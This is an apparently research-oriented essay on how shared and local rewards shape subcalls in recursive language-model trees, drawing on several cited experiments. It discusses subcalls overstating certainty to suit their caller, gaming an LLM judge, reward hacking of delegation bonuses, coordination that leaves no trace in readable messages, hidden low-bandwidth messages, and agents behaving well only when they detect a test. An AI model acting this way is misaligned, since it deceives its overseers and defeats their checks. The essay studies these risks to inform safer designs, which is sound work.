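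Coordination on the training tasks isn't enough to justify fears that subcalls would deceive an overseer together or protect one another from correction. The nodes would also have to keep working for the same end in new situations, where no past reward has shaped their replies. That would require something like the third meaning, which a shared reward isn't enough to establish.

### Testing a subcall with a fixed prompt

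An experiment could separate these meanings by keeping a subcall's prompt fixed and changing only what its caller is rewarded for. If the subcall's accuracy on its own question changes after training, training has adapted it to its caller.

The unclear clauses would work well for this. A developer could collect clauses whose correct reading is now known and write a fixed prompt for each, asking for the probability that it lets the supplier terminate. The prompt would not mention the caller. The developer would then train several copies of the same child, each with a different frozen caller:

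- One caller behaves like the cautious root in the earlier example, so overstatement pays.
- One passes the child's number on to the lawyer and earns a reward based on its squared error, so honesty pays.
- One ignores the child's number, so nothing the child writes affects the reward.

Afterwards, the developer would compare the copies' squared errors on new clauses. If a shared reward leaves a subcall focused on the question it was asked, the three copies should be about equally accurate. If it produces coordinated behaviour, the copy with the cautious caller should be less accurate than the copy whose caller needs an accurate number, and its answers should tend to be too certain.

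Testing 100 clauses with even odds would be enough to detect a large effect. If a child had switched completely to overstating, its average squared error on those clauses would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. The standard error of the higher figure is about 0.05, so the increase would be five standard errors. Training runs also differ by chance, so the developer would need several for each caller.

The callers should be separate frozen models at first. If the root and the child share weights and both learn, changing the root's reward could alter the child's replies as a side effect of training the root. A later version could train both and compare the result with a tree in which the child's replies don't count towards the update.

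This would test only for coordinated behaviour. The modelling equivalence would hold whatever the results were, and a change in accuracy wouldn't show whether the child had acquired a goal or a habit.

To test for goals, the developer could stop training and then add a fact about a new caller to the prompt, such as that this caller misreads high probabilities as low ones. A child that chooses replies for their effect on the final answer would adjust its number immediately, while a child with a fixed habit of overstating would keep overstating.

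The untrained model would need the same test, since a helpful language model may adapt to its reader simply because that seems to fit the prompt. Only an increase over that baseline would count as an effect of the shared reward. Even a clear increase wouldn't show whether the child was optimizing for the final answer, the tree's reward or its own return. A further test with a separate bonus for the child's reply might help distinguish them.

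Nobody seems to have published this experiment for a recursive language model. The translation experiment came closest, but Lee and colleagues added rewards that scored the English directly, which changed the first model's local incentives but not which English output would help the next model. An inexpensive first test could keep the French sentences and replace German with another target language, to see whether the English drifts in a different direction.

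## Whether context limits keep each subcall bounded

Even if a shared reward adapts subcalls to their callers, one could doubt that this matters much, because each subcall has so little context. If the root splits the 500-page contract evenly, the subcall that reads clause 41 gets about 5,500 tokens and ends as soon as it replies.

There is a strong case for relying on these limits to keep a subcall from carrying out a plan that spans several calls. The subcall will have ended before the later steps, and it can't pass instructions forward through its history because the next call starts with an empty one. It has no information about whether it is one layer below the root or three, or whether its reply will settle the question or go unread. It can act only through that reply, which the software records as plain text that anyone can read.

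All of this is true of a well-isolated subcall, and some of it is useful for safety, but it only describes what the subcall lacks during a single run. Training draws on thousands of runs and can fit a subcall's behavior to events that never appear in its context.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein describe a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a dangerous area and is worth 0 to him. The second leads home and is worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. He can't tell the exits apart, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

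He therefore needs one rule for both exits. If the rule is to leave, he always leaves at the first exit and gets 0. If it is to continue, he ends up at the motel and gets 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance. Let *p* be the probability that he continues at any exit he reaches. His expected payoff is

0 × (1 − p) + 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best rule is therefore to continue two times out of three, for an expected payoff of 4/3.

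Two subcalls with identical prompts can be in the same position. Suppose the root's code reads the contract in rounds. After each round, it sends a fresh call the same short prompt asking whether to stop. Stopping after the first round misses the key schedule and scores 0. Stopping after the second scores 4. If neither call stops the search, the root runs out of time and gives a vague answer that scores 1. The two calls read the same text and run on the same weights, so they must choose "continue" with the same probability.

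A shared reward trains that probability towards 2/3. The first call happens in every run, and the second happens in a fraction *p* of them. If the first call says "continue", the run earns 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p on average. If the second call says it, the run earns 1. Weighting each call by how often it happens gives

- continue: (4 − 3p) + p × 1 = 4 − 2p
- stop: 0 + p × 4 = 4p

Training raises *p* when it is below 2/3, because continuing earns more, and lowers it when it is above 2/3, because stopping earns more. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this calculation. For any forgetful decision-maker, sums like these are the slopes of the expected payoff, so methods that follow the slope settle where no single change of action would help.

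Neither call's context shows which of the two it is or includes any record of earlier runs. Training used the results of many earlier runs to arrive at the figure of 2/3 and stored it in the weights, which act as standing instructions for calls that can't communicate with each other.

This also limits what an overseer can learn by reading the calls' messages. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* points out that the driver's two decisions are correlated only because of his imperfect memory. Likewise, the two subcalls in the example coordinate without communicating with each other, so their messages contain no evidence of it.

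### Forgetful without being short-sighted

The same driver shows how forgetting differs from short-sightedness. Leave his memory as it is, but credit each choice only with a payoff that follows immediately. Continuing past the first exit now earns nothing, because the payoff comes later. The two sums become

- continue: 0 + p × 1 = p
- stop: 0 + p × 4 = 4p

Stopping earns more whenever *p* is above zero, so training keeps lowering *p*, and the expected payoff of the whole trip falls towards zero. At *p* = 0.1, it is 0.37. Both drivers have the same information and the same bad memory, but learn opposite habits because their credit horizons differ.

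*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) contains a similar case that is closer to a subcall's work. An agent guesses what an image shows until it is right. It loses points for each wrong guess and doesn't remember its earlier guesses. If training counts only the present guess, the agent does best by always naming the most likely label. If training counts every later guess equally, it does best by choosing each label with a probability proportional to the square root of that label's likelihood.

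Suppose a clause has two possible readings, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the root keeps sending the same prompt to fresh calls until a checker accepts the reply. To minimize the average number of wrong attempts, each call should choose between the readings in proportion to the square roots of their probabilities. That ratio is 2 to 1, so each call should give the more likely reading two times out of three. The tree then makes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 wrong attempts on average. If every call gave the more likely reading, the tree would never finish when the less likely one was correct.

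The mixed habit is worse, though, at answering the question in the prompt. It is right on the first attempt only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for always giving the more likely reading. Training still favors the mixed habit because of calls that may come afterwards, even though no call has access to the others.

A capable subcall might think about its position instead of following a habit. Piccione and Rubinstein thought this would undermine the driver's plan. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so any exit he arrives at has a 60 per cent chance of being the first. If he could then choose a new probability of driving on for the rest of the trip, he would lower it from 2/3 to 1/3. They called this a paradox, but Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no inconsistency.

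Whether the driver has reason to abandon his plan depends on what he can change. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) describes Aumann's approach, in which the driver controls only his present action. Leaving now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. A subcall likewise controls only its own reply. It can work out the odds without knowing where it is in the tree, and if it chooses its reply to maximize the root reward, it has no reason to depart from the policy it learned.

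### How much small contexts can compute together

Small contexts also limit the whole tree much less than one might expect. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) studied what a tree can compute when no call may read more than a fixed amount of text. They define the active context as the text the running call can see. It excludes the text of callers waiting for a reply, because the software can store that text elsewhere.

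Suppose the largest active context allowed is *S* tokens, which is at least the length of the input. Without subcalls, a model can solve only problems that an ordinary computer can solve in roughly *S*² steps or fewer. Yang and colleagues prove that a tree of unlimited depth can solve any problem that takes a number of steps exponential in *S*.

One of their proofs breaks the computation into very small questions, such as which symbol is at a given position in the computer's memory at a given step. A call can answer its question by making new calls about the previous step. Each call needs little more than the input, a step number and a position. The two numbers are short even for enormous computations, since forty binary digits are enough to number a trillion steps.

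The theorem requires deep trees. Yang and colleagues show that a tree with a fixed depth limit can solve only what a single model could solve by repeatedly summarising its own notes. But deep trees can be very wasteful, because calls that don't share earlier answers repeat one another's work. If each question leads to three questions about the previous step, going back twenty steps takes about 3.5 billion calls.

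Calls in the theorem are "small" only in that their working notes are short. Each call can still read the whole input, whereas the contract's leaves see much less. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on logic puzzles, they similarly put the original problem at the top of every call's context so that every subtask would keep access to the overall objective. A short context can therefore still include the whole tree's objective.

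Their other experiment came closer to isolating each call. They trained a small model to decide whether a player can force a win from a position in Go on a 4×4 board. Each call evaluated one position, made new calls to evaluate the positions that could follow, and returned only "win" or "lose". On 10,000 test positions, no call had more than 54 tokens in context, while a model that wrote out the whole search in one sequence had up to 16,356.

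| Method | Full search correct | Full search correct, longer searches than in training |
|---|---|---|
| One long sequence | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| One sequence with notes summarised | 71.0% | 5.6% |
| Recursive calls | 91.8% | 38.5% |

The tree searches for a forced win many moves ahead, although each call's context contains little more than one board. Small contexts therefore don't make a tree short-sighted. But someone who trusts context limits could also cite this experiment, because each call learned by copying an exact solver, which gives the correct verdict on a position regardless of which call requests it. No call was rewarded for the root's result. The tree's foresight came from many calls solving their own subproblems correctly, much as supporters of HCH had hoped.

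### Handing the rest of a job to a fresh call

A subcall won't be there to carry out the later steps of a plan, which was part of the case for relying on context limits, but a successor can carry them out instead. Two of the inventors of recursive language models tested such an arrangement in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026). A harness is the software around a model that controls, among other things, what each call's context contains.

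Each test consisted of four tasks in a random order, drawn from a set of 87 that the model RLM-27B could solve 97.5 per cent of the time. The model had to answer one task correctly before it received the question and material for the next, and it had at most two attempts at each.

Left to itself, RLM-27B worked through all four tasks in one growing context. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab then trained it on synthetic examples of a different method, in which a call solves one task and starts a fresh call to deal with all the rest. That call does the same, so the job passes down a chain of calls that each do one part of it. (Programmers call this pattern tail recursion.) They ran 2,000 tests of each version:

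| Version | All four tasks solved, RLM-27B | All four tasks solved, original model |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to hand over | 55.2% | 19.3% |
| A hint to hand over | 47.2% | 12.4% |
| Training on examples of handing over | 77.5% | 9.9% |

Qwen3.8-27B, the model from which RLM-27B was made, solved the same 87 tasks only 57.7 per cent of the time, and handing over made its results worse. Fresh contexts seem to help only when a call can do its own part reliably and has learned how to pass on the rest. If RLM-27B's successes were independent, a success rate of 97.5 per cent per task would mean solving all four tasks about 90 per cent of the time. The handover method closed much, but not all, of the gap between 55 and 90 per cent.

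A job can therefore last longer than any single call that works on it. The call on the third task can continue without a record of the first because it receives the information it needs. But the experiment is not evidence that such calls become far-sighted. The model learned to hand over work by imitating examples, without a shared reward, and each call could succeed just by solving its own task and following a routine.

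The result makes it harder to oversee a tree by reading individual prompts. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab attribute the success of recursive harnesses to each call getting the kind of prompt the model already handles well, even when the overall task is new to it. A person who reads one of those prompts may therefore see only a routine request and not learn what is unusual about the job it belongs to.

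### What context limits prevent

A subcall's reply can depend only on what it was shown, what training has put in the weights, and chance. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* uses a planted clue to show the value of limiting what a subcall is shown. In its experiments, two versions of the same small network were trained on arithmetic problems. One read the full record of the calculation, and the other read only the subproblem it was working on. The clue was a number deep inside the calculation that always matched the final answer in one set of training problems.

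Both versions scored 100 per cent on new problems of the same kind. When the planted number no longer matched the answer, the version that read everything fell to 7.0 per cent and gave the planted number 92.7 per cent of the time. The version with isolated contexts still scored 87.3 per cent, because it had never been able to see the planted number. The accompanying proof shows that a model that reads only the subproblem must treat it the same way whatever surrounds it. If the model learned the right answer to a subproblem in training, it will give that answer inside any larger problem. The guarantee doesn't cover subproblems that weren't in its training.

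In those experiments, however, the training data included the correct output for every step, whereas a shared reward scores only the root's answer. Isolation determines which text a reply can depend on, but not whether the reply is a good answer to the question in that text. The child that learned to report 1.0 for a clause with even odds still meets the isolation condition, because it gives the same report wherever the prompt appears.

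Isolation can still make such a habit easier to catch. Tewolde and colleagues give safety testing as a reason to want forgetful AI systems. An agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends, much as the software in some Volkswagen diesel cars detected emissions tests and lowered emissions during them. For a test to be reliable, the agent must be unable to tell the test from real use and must forget whether it has been tested before.

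A subcall that sees only a clause comes close to meeting both conditions. A developer can copy its prompt, run it a thousand times outside the tree, and expect the same mix of replies as in real use. If the subcall's reports to the lawyer overstate its certainty, its test reports will too, and the developer can compare those with the correct readings. Testing loses this advantage if real prompts contain something that test prompts lack, such as a client's name.

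Developers can use the same isolation in training. The root receives only the text of a subcall's reply, so it can practise delegating without real subcalls. For three of their benchmarks, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab built practice tasks that replaced subcalls' replies with prepared answers.

Context limits also cap how much information calls can pass to one another. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most 16.6 bits, so a ten-token reply carries at most 166 bits. A probability rounded to one decimal place has eleven possible values and carries about 3.5 bits. If each of the sixty leaves could reply only "yes" or "no", the root would receive at most 60 bits in total, which leaves little room for a hidden message.

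The cap has to cover every route between calls, including the arguments in the prompt, the returned text, and any files or variables that more than one call can reach. Piccione and Rubinstein had to assume that their driver couldn't use an outside aid to keep track of his position. If he could make a pencil mark on the dashboard when he passed an exit, he would always find the right one and get a payoff of 4 instead of 4/3. In the tree, a shared variable that counted the rounds would likewise let a call tell which round it was in.

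The caller could also write "this is the second round" in the prompt, and a shared reward would favour this because it helps the tree. A 5,500-token limit leaves plenty of room for the lawyer's question and a summary of the root's plan.

### Low-bandwidth overseers

Researchers working on iterated amplification, the training cycle meant to approach HCH, had already considered keeping messages very short. In this cycle, the model learns to copy the answers of a person called the overseer. The researchers compared a high-bandwidth overseer, who reads long passages and uses ordinary judgement, with a low-bandwidth overseer, who sees only a small piece of text at a time.

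The concern about the high-bandwidth version was that a long input might mislead or manipulate the overseer, and a model that learned from the overseer's mistake could pass it on to later rounds. Short inputs leave less room for manipulation. There are also fewer possible short inputs, so developers can check a larger share of them in advance.

The drawback of a tight context limit is that someone has to work out how to split every task into very small pieces without losing usefulness or safety. For example, a fluent translator can often tell that a sentence sounds sarcastic, but a person who sees only two words at a time needs explicit rules, and nobody may know how to write them. Some researchers doubted that a low-bandwidth system could compete with other kinds of AI. One alternative was to let the overseer read more and filter out dangerous inputs.

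The theorem from Yang and colleagues is somewhat encouraging for the low-bandwidth approach, because it shows that short working notes needn't limit what a tree can compute. But in the theorem every call can read the full input, and the tree may need an impractical number of calls. The theorem is also about computation, so it doesn't show how to split up a judgement that nobody can put into rules.

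Limiting message length protects an overseer from what other people or models might write. In a tree trained on a shared reward, the pressure to distort reports comes from the training itself. A length limit won't prevent this distortion, because reporting 1.0 instead of 0.5 takes no extra space.

Very short replies can even make the problem worse, because an honest one-word reply leaves out almost everything the caller needs. Suppose a child may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a clause permits termination, and the true probability that it does is 0.3. After a "no", the root tells the lawyer that the supplier can't terminate, which is right 70 per cent of the time, so the average reward is 0.7. After a "yes", the root runs a further check that always finds the right answer but lowers the reward by 0.1, so the reward is 0.9.

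The shared reward trains the child to say "yes" about a clause that probably doesn't permit termination. If the child could report a probability of 0.3, the root could order the check itself, and the honest report would also earn 0.9. Shortening replies to leave less room for hidden messages may therefore give subcalls more reason to answer a different question from the one in their prompts.

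## Whether a separate reward for each subcall keeps it bounded

Because "yes" raises the root reward, a child learns to answer "yes" when asked whether a clause permits termination, even though it probably doesn't. A developer can remove that incentive by scoring the child on whether it correctly answers the question in its prompt. If the probability that the clause permits termination is 0.3, "no" is right 70 per cent of the time, so this score trains the child to say "no". The tree then gets a reward of 0.7 instead of 0.9, at least until the root learns to run its further check after a "no" as well.

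A score of this kind is a local reward. For a subcall at the bottom of the tree, it shortens the credit horizon to the subcall's own reply. It shortens the horizon much less for subcalls near the top, and the same weights are still used in every role in the tree, including the root.

### How far each reward reaches

Take a tree in which every node above the bottom makes three subcalls, with four levels below the root. It has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 nodes. Under a shared reward, what happens at any of the 121 can change how strongly training reinforces any other. (Some nodes finish before others start, so 121 is strictly an upper limit on a node's credit horizon.)

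Under a local reward, a node's score depends on its own answer. That answer depends on the replies from its subcalls, which depend on the replies from theirs. The node's credit horizon therefore includes the node itself and every call below it.

| Level | Nodes | Credit horizon, shared reward | Credit horizon, local reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 1 | 121 | 121 |
| First level below | 3 | 121 | 40 |
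| Second | 9 | 121 | 13 |
| Third | 27 | 121 | 4 |
| Leaves | 81 | 121 | 1 |

With local rewards, the average is 547 ÷ 121, or about 4.5 nodes. This average makes the tree look more bounded than it is, because two-thirds of the nodes are leaves. The three nodes just below the root still have a third of the tree each. They also determine how large jobs are split up, so if long-range planning is useful anywhere in the tree, it is useful there.

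Local rewards also give a node an incentive to influence the calls below it, because their replies affect its score, but no incentive to influence its caller. In the simplest version of the contract reader, with sixty leaves directly under the root, every subcall would have a credit horizon of one node.

A developer can also score each node separately without giving it a local reward. *Tree-based Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Memory System* (2026) describes TreeMem, in which a builder, a summariser and a responder work in turn. During training, the software tries several continuations of each action and averages their final rewards. If a summary leads to a right answer in three continuations out of four, its score is 0.75. Like the counterfactual baseline, this score is a less noisy measure of the summary's effect on the final answer, so the summariser's credit horizon is as long as under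 a shared reward.

### Summarising a novel in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built an early tree with local rewards. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, most of them far too long for its 2,048-token window. A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised the summaries in groups, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. Christiano co-wrote the paper, and the team considered the method a form of iterated amplification.

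Wu and colleagues treated each node as a separate episode and passed no reward between nodes. People compared two summaries of the same input, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trained the summariser using those predictions as the reward.

This was stricter than the local rewards in the table, and it gave every node, including the root, a credit horizon of one. The people comparing summaries judged them only against the text the model had read, which for a higher node was a set of lower-level summaries. So even the root could score well by summarising its input faithfully, whether or not that input was true to the book.

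The drawback of rewarding each subcall separately was that no subcall's reward fell when mistakes built up. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants to dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Summaries of whole books scored well below summaries of individual pieces, and only a little over 5 per cent of the best model's book summaries earned 6 points out of 7.

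Wu and colleagues would have preferred people to judge each summary against the full section of the book it covered. A node would then have lost points for its subcalls' mistakes, and so had the longer credit horizon in the table. They chose the simpler method partly because their models could read so little text at once.

A program did all the splitting in this tree, so no node wrote instructions for another, which nodes in a recursive language model do constantly.

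### Recursive Agent Optimization, step by step

Recursive Agent Optimization applies local rewards to subtasks that the model invents. Its three main parts are a reward for each node, a baseline and a weighting by depth (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, *Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO)*, project page).

The model first attempts each task eight times, which produces eight trees. Every node in every tree then gets a reward:

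R = s + λ · (average s of its direct subcalls)

Here *s* is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the node did its own task, and λ sets the size of a bonus for good delegation. Suppose the subcall that handles Schedule 9 returns the right definition, so *s* is 1, and three of its four subcalls succeed. If λ is 0.4, its reward is 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3.

The software then subtracts a baseline, the average root reward in the other seven attempts. If there is no delegation bonus and two of those seven attempts succeeded, the baseline is 2/7, or about 0.29. A leaf that quotes clause 41 correctly then has an advantage of +0.71, even if its tree gives the lawyer a wrong answer. Under a shared reward, that wrong answer would give the leaf an advantage of −0.29.

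The baseline lets root rewards from other attempts change the size of a leaf's update. This doesn't train the leaf to optimize for final answers, because it can't affect attempts it isn't part of. *Recursive Agent Optimization* proves that the baseline leaves the average update unchanged.

Finally, the software weights nodes by depth, so that the many nodes at the bottom don't dominate the update. A node at level *d* gets the weight

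w_d = N ÷ ((D + 1) · N_d)

where *N* is the number of nodes, *D* + 1 the number of levels and N_d the number of nodes at that level. In the 121-node tree, the root has a weight of 24.2 and each leaf about 0.3. Each of the five levels therefore contributes a fifth of the total.

Using the table above, the average credit horizon is 4.5 nodes if each node counts equally, but (121 + 40 + 13 + 4 + 1) ÷ 5 = 35.8 nodes with depth weighting. The leaves are no less bounded than before, but nodes with long horizons now contribute much more to the updates of the shared weights.

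### Local and shared rewards on the same task

Gandhi and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on TextCraft-Synth, a game in which a model makes a target item by following invented recipes. Some ingredients have to be made first, and the model can delegate making them to subcalls. A program can check exactly whether a subcall made what its caller asked for.

They trained four versions for 100 steps each. The paper gives these success rates:

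| Reward for subcalls | With depth weighting | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Their own success | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The root reward | 0.79 | 0.61 |

Local rewards improved success by 10 points with depth weighting and by 14 without it. We would expect this if a shared reward gives most subcalls a very faint signal. A developer who wants shorter credit horizons may therefore not have to give up performance, at least on a task like this. But the comparison came after only 100 steps, so some of the gap may just reflect faster learning.

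The comparison doesn't show whether the locally trained subcalls were more bounded, because it measured only how often the trees succeeded. A follow-up could test this by training two models under each kind of reward, then running one model's callers with the subcalls of the other model in its pair. If training has fitted the subcalls to their particular callers, success should fall after the swap, and it should fall further for the pair trained on the root reward than for the pair trained on local rewards.

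Depth weighting helped by 14 points with local rewards and 18 with the root reward. Developers therefore have a practical reason to use it, even though it shifts training towards the nodes with the longest horizons.

### A bonus for delegating

A caller can also misuse the bonus for good delegation. In a second experiment on the same game, Gandhi and colleagues compared the bonus above, which depends on the *share* of subcalls that succeed, with one that depends on the *number*. With the second bonus and λ at 0.4, ten successful subcalls add 4 points, while solving the caller's own task adds only 1.

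The model learned to launch many subcalls on easy, unnecessary tasks. Training steps took longer and longer, and the success rate collapsed after step 40. Training stayed stable with the share-based bonus.

The share-based bonus never exceeds 0.4, so extra subcalls add no reward. But a caller can still get the full bonus by delegating one trivial task. Gandhi and colleagues used the bonus in only one of their three main experiments, a test on long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games. They used it to encourage delegation because the model delegated too little at first.

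Without the bonus, their update rule credits each node only with its own reward, so a caller gets no direct credit for its subcalls' success. This isn't obvious from their stated objective, which averages rewards over subtasks that the model itself creates. Creating easier subtasks can raise that average, and the full gradient would reward callers for doing so, but their update omits that term.

### Rubrics written before the work

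A pass-or-fail score can't separate a good reply from a barely adequate one, and many subtasks have no program to check them. Lyu and colleagues have the caller write a rubric when it delegates, with a few criteria whose weights add up to 1.

For the subcall on Schedule 9, the caller might give a weight of 0.5 to quoting the definition exactly, 0.3 to listing every exception and 0.2 to giving clause numbers. If the reply earns full marks on the first and last criteria and half marks on the exceptions, its score is 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.85. A separate call to the same model marks the reply. A subcall that doesn't finish its task gets zero.

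The software freezes the rubric before the subcall starts, so the caller can't adjust the criteria to suit the result. The root doesn't get a rubric, because the environment can check its answer.

An untrained model writes rubrics that don't track success very well, so Lyu and colleagues train that skill too. They keep the root reward out of this training because the model could otherwise raise its marks by drifting towards criteria it finds easy to meet, such as "gives a clear answer".

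Instead, the software copies the state of the task at the moment of delegation and has the model attempt the same subtask eight times. An outside check labels each attempt as a success or a failure. The rubric then has to score each success above each failure by some margin δ. For a success with score s_i and a failure with score s_j, the penalty is

max(0, δ − s_i + s_j)

With a margin of 0.1, a rubric that scores a success at 0.6 and a failure at 0.7 gets a penalty of 0.2. If it scores the success at 0.85 instead, the penalty is zero. The training signal for rubric writing therefore depends on whether the subtask succeeded, not on the final answer.

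The reward for decomposition does depend on the final answer. For each delegation, Lyu and colleagues multiply the root reward by the fraction of the tree's leaves that fall under that delegation. In the 121-node tree, each of the root's delegations covers 27 of 81 leaves, so it earns a third of a point if the final answer is right. A delegation to a single leaf earns 1/81. If the final answer is wrong, every delegation earns zero.

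This leaf-coverage reward applies only to the instructions a node writes for a subcall. A node three levels below the root has a credit horizon of 4 nodes when it does its own work, but all 121 when it writes those instructions. The reward that keeps subcalls bounded therefore doesn't fully cover the instructions they receive.

By the formula alone, passing the entire job to one child is the best delegation, since it covers every leaf and earns a full point. Lyu and colleagues don't report that their model learned to do this. They use the leaf-coverage reward in only two of every twenty updates; sixteen of the others are for doing the work and two are for writing rubrics.

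The method was tested on TextCraft-Synth and on TextWorld-Sync, where several agents cook dishes in a shared simulated world. If one agent takes the only knife, the others have to wait. No program can check the subtasks in TextWorld-Sync, so a language model labels them.

| Training method | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive Agent Optimization | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Rubric scores, with no training in writing rubrics | 72.3% | 51.1% |
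| Rubric scores, with that training | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, plus the leaf-coverage reward | 74.3% | 65.1% |

The leaf-coverage reward made no real difference in crafting, where subtasks are nearly independent. In the shared kitchen it added almost 5 points on average, and on the hardest tasks it raised success from 5 to 23 per cent. These are averages of three runs, and the kitchen results varied a fair amount between them.

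A signal from the whole job helps when one subtask affects the next, as with the two doors in Dietterich's example. Developers will therefore be most tempted to bring back the root reward on tasks where subcalls affect one another, which are also the tasks where bounded subcalls would matter most. The evidence for this is thin, though. When Lyu and colleagues added the leaf-coverage reward to plain Recursive Agent Optimization, it didn't help on either benchmark.

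### One model in every role

Even a perfect local reward applies only to the role it scores. The same weights produce both leaf and root answers, and the root is always trained on the final reward. If the root learns to sound confident because lawyers' questions have definite answers, its leaves may start to sound confident too, even though their own rewards don't favour it.

Two results suggest that training in one role changes performance in others. Wu and colleagues found that their best large model trained on the full tree wrote better high-level summaries but worse low-level ones than a model trained on a small part of the tree. They suspected that the full-tree training had spent too little time on the lowest level.

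Lyu and colleagues provide a cleaner example. In one version, they trained the model to write rubrics but still scored its subcalls with ordinary pass-or-fail labels, so the rubrics never affected the reward for doing the work. Success on crafting was 72.5 per cent, up from 68.9 with Recursive Agent Optimization, but success in the kitchen was 45.6 per cent, down from 51.9. Some of the difference may come from the one update in nine that trained rubric writing instead of the work itself. The rest must have come through the shared weights.

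Both results are about skill and don't show that a leaf adopts the root's aim of getting the final answer right. A model could learn to behave differently in the two roles if their prompts look different enough. In most of Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, however, subtasks resembled smaller versions of the main task, so a node asked to make two planks would have little information about whether that was the whole task.

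A developer could use separate weights for the leaves, or freeze the workers as the Kimi Team did. With either change, the tree would no longer be made up of copies of one model that learn together.

### Callers that write their aims into the task

A local reward scores a subcall on how well it answers the question it was asked. Its caller chooses that question and is rewarded for the result it gets by using the answer. The cautious root from the earlier example does better when it reads 1.0 than when it reads 0.5. If it can't get 1.0 from an honest child, it can ask a different question, such as "Is termination possible under this clause? Reply 1 for yes and 0 for no." The correct answer is then 1, and the child receives the full local reward for giving it.

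The caller in *AOrchestra* (2026) works almost entirely through what it tells its helpers. It can't act on the environment itself and has only two tools, one to delegate and one to submit the final answer. It also chooses the context each helper receives.

Rubrics give the caller a second way to influence the subcall, because the caller could make "commits to a definite answer" worth half the marks. Lyu and colleagues' ranking penalty limits this by reducing the rubric writer's reward when a criterion raises the scores of failed attempts, but it works only as well as the outside check that decides which attempts failed.

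Still, local rewards make distortion easier to detect. Under a shared reward, a child can learn to write 1.0 for a toss-up with nothing in its prompt to show why. With a well-checked local reward, the child has no incentive to do this, so the caller has to put the distortion into the prompt, where an overseer can find it.

The advantage of a separate reward shrinks as prompts get longer. If a caller pastes the lawyer's question and its own plan into the subtask, then asks for "whatever helps most", the final answer becomes part of the child's task. A judge who scores the child on those instructions will also be scoring it on the final answer, or at least on a guess about it.

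### Gaming the judge

When no program can check a subtask, a person or a model has to judge it, and the subcall then learns to satisfy that judge. Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to score subcalls in two of their three main experiments, the game transcripts and a set of research questions that require many web searches. For the research questions, the judge of the root's answer had a correct answer to compare it with, but the judge of a subcall's answer did not.

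The judge's instructions in *Recursive Agent Optimization* rule out some tricks. On the game transcripts, the judge must fail a subcall that searched for matching words instead of reading the passage, even if its answer looks right. On the research questions, it must fail a subcall that forwards nearly its whole task to another one. These rules cover only the tricks that someone has thought of. For example, a judge that can't tell whether a clause permits termination may give better marks to a reply that sounds certain. The child would then learn to overstate in order to persuade the judge instead of the root.

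Lyu and colleagues added a reward for rubrics that spread scores widely across several attempts, reasoning that a good rubric distinguishes between attempts. Success on TextCraft-Synth fell from 74.8 to 65.8 per cent. A rubric can spread scores widely and still rank the attempts in the wrong order, or give different scores to attempts that all failed.

They also say that a model that writes and applies its own rubrics could game them, and they don't know how well their safeguard would work if outside checks were rarer or less accurate. All their experiments used one small model on two simulated tasks.

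### How selection can undo a short horizon

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives an older reason to doubt that short-sighted rewards guarantee short-sighted behaviour. In its experiments, mentioned earlier, a simple policy-gradient learner became selfish instead of generous to its future self.

They also trained a population of these learners side by side. At regular intervals, the software replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth and slightly changed the learning rates. Each learner's own training was as short-sighted as before.

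In large populations, the learners often became generous. A few happened to be generous early on, and the software copied them because they were benefiting from their past generosity when it compared scores. More frequent comparisons made this more likely. It could happen even when the software compared scores after every round, since an agent that was generous in one round had probably been generous in the round before.

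The effect also appeared in a simulated news recommender. With population training, the recommender learned to predict clicks faster, and its users' interests drifted further from their starting point. One attempted remedy was to rotate learners among several copies of the environment, so that the later benefits of one learner's actions went to another. This worked well in the simple game but not in the recommender.

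A developer of recursive models could recreate this outer loop by accident. Suppose a company trains ten versions with strictly local rewards and releases the one whose trees answer the most questions correctly. If the subcalls in one version slant their answers to suit a cautious root, and this makes its trees more accurate, the company will tend to pick that version.

A single choice among ten versions is weak selection, since it carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. It can pick out a tendency that arose by chance but can't build a complicated strategy. If the company trains the next ten versions from the winner and repeats this many times, the selection on the root reward adds up. This extension to trees is an inference from Krueger and colleagues' results, and neither Gandhi's team nor Lyu's tested for it.

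The idea soon reached recursive trees in a different form, in the book summariser that Leike also worked on. The model's low-level summaries became its inputs higher up, so each round of training changed what the higher nodes received. Wu and colleagues cite the 2020 paper for the name of this effect. They considered it a source of errors, because the model kept receiving inputs unlike those it had trained on. They didn't examine whether it gave the model an incentive to write summaries that would be easier to summarise later.

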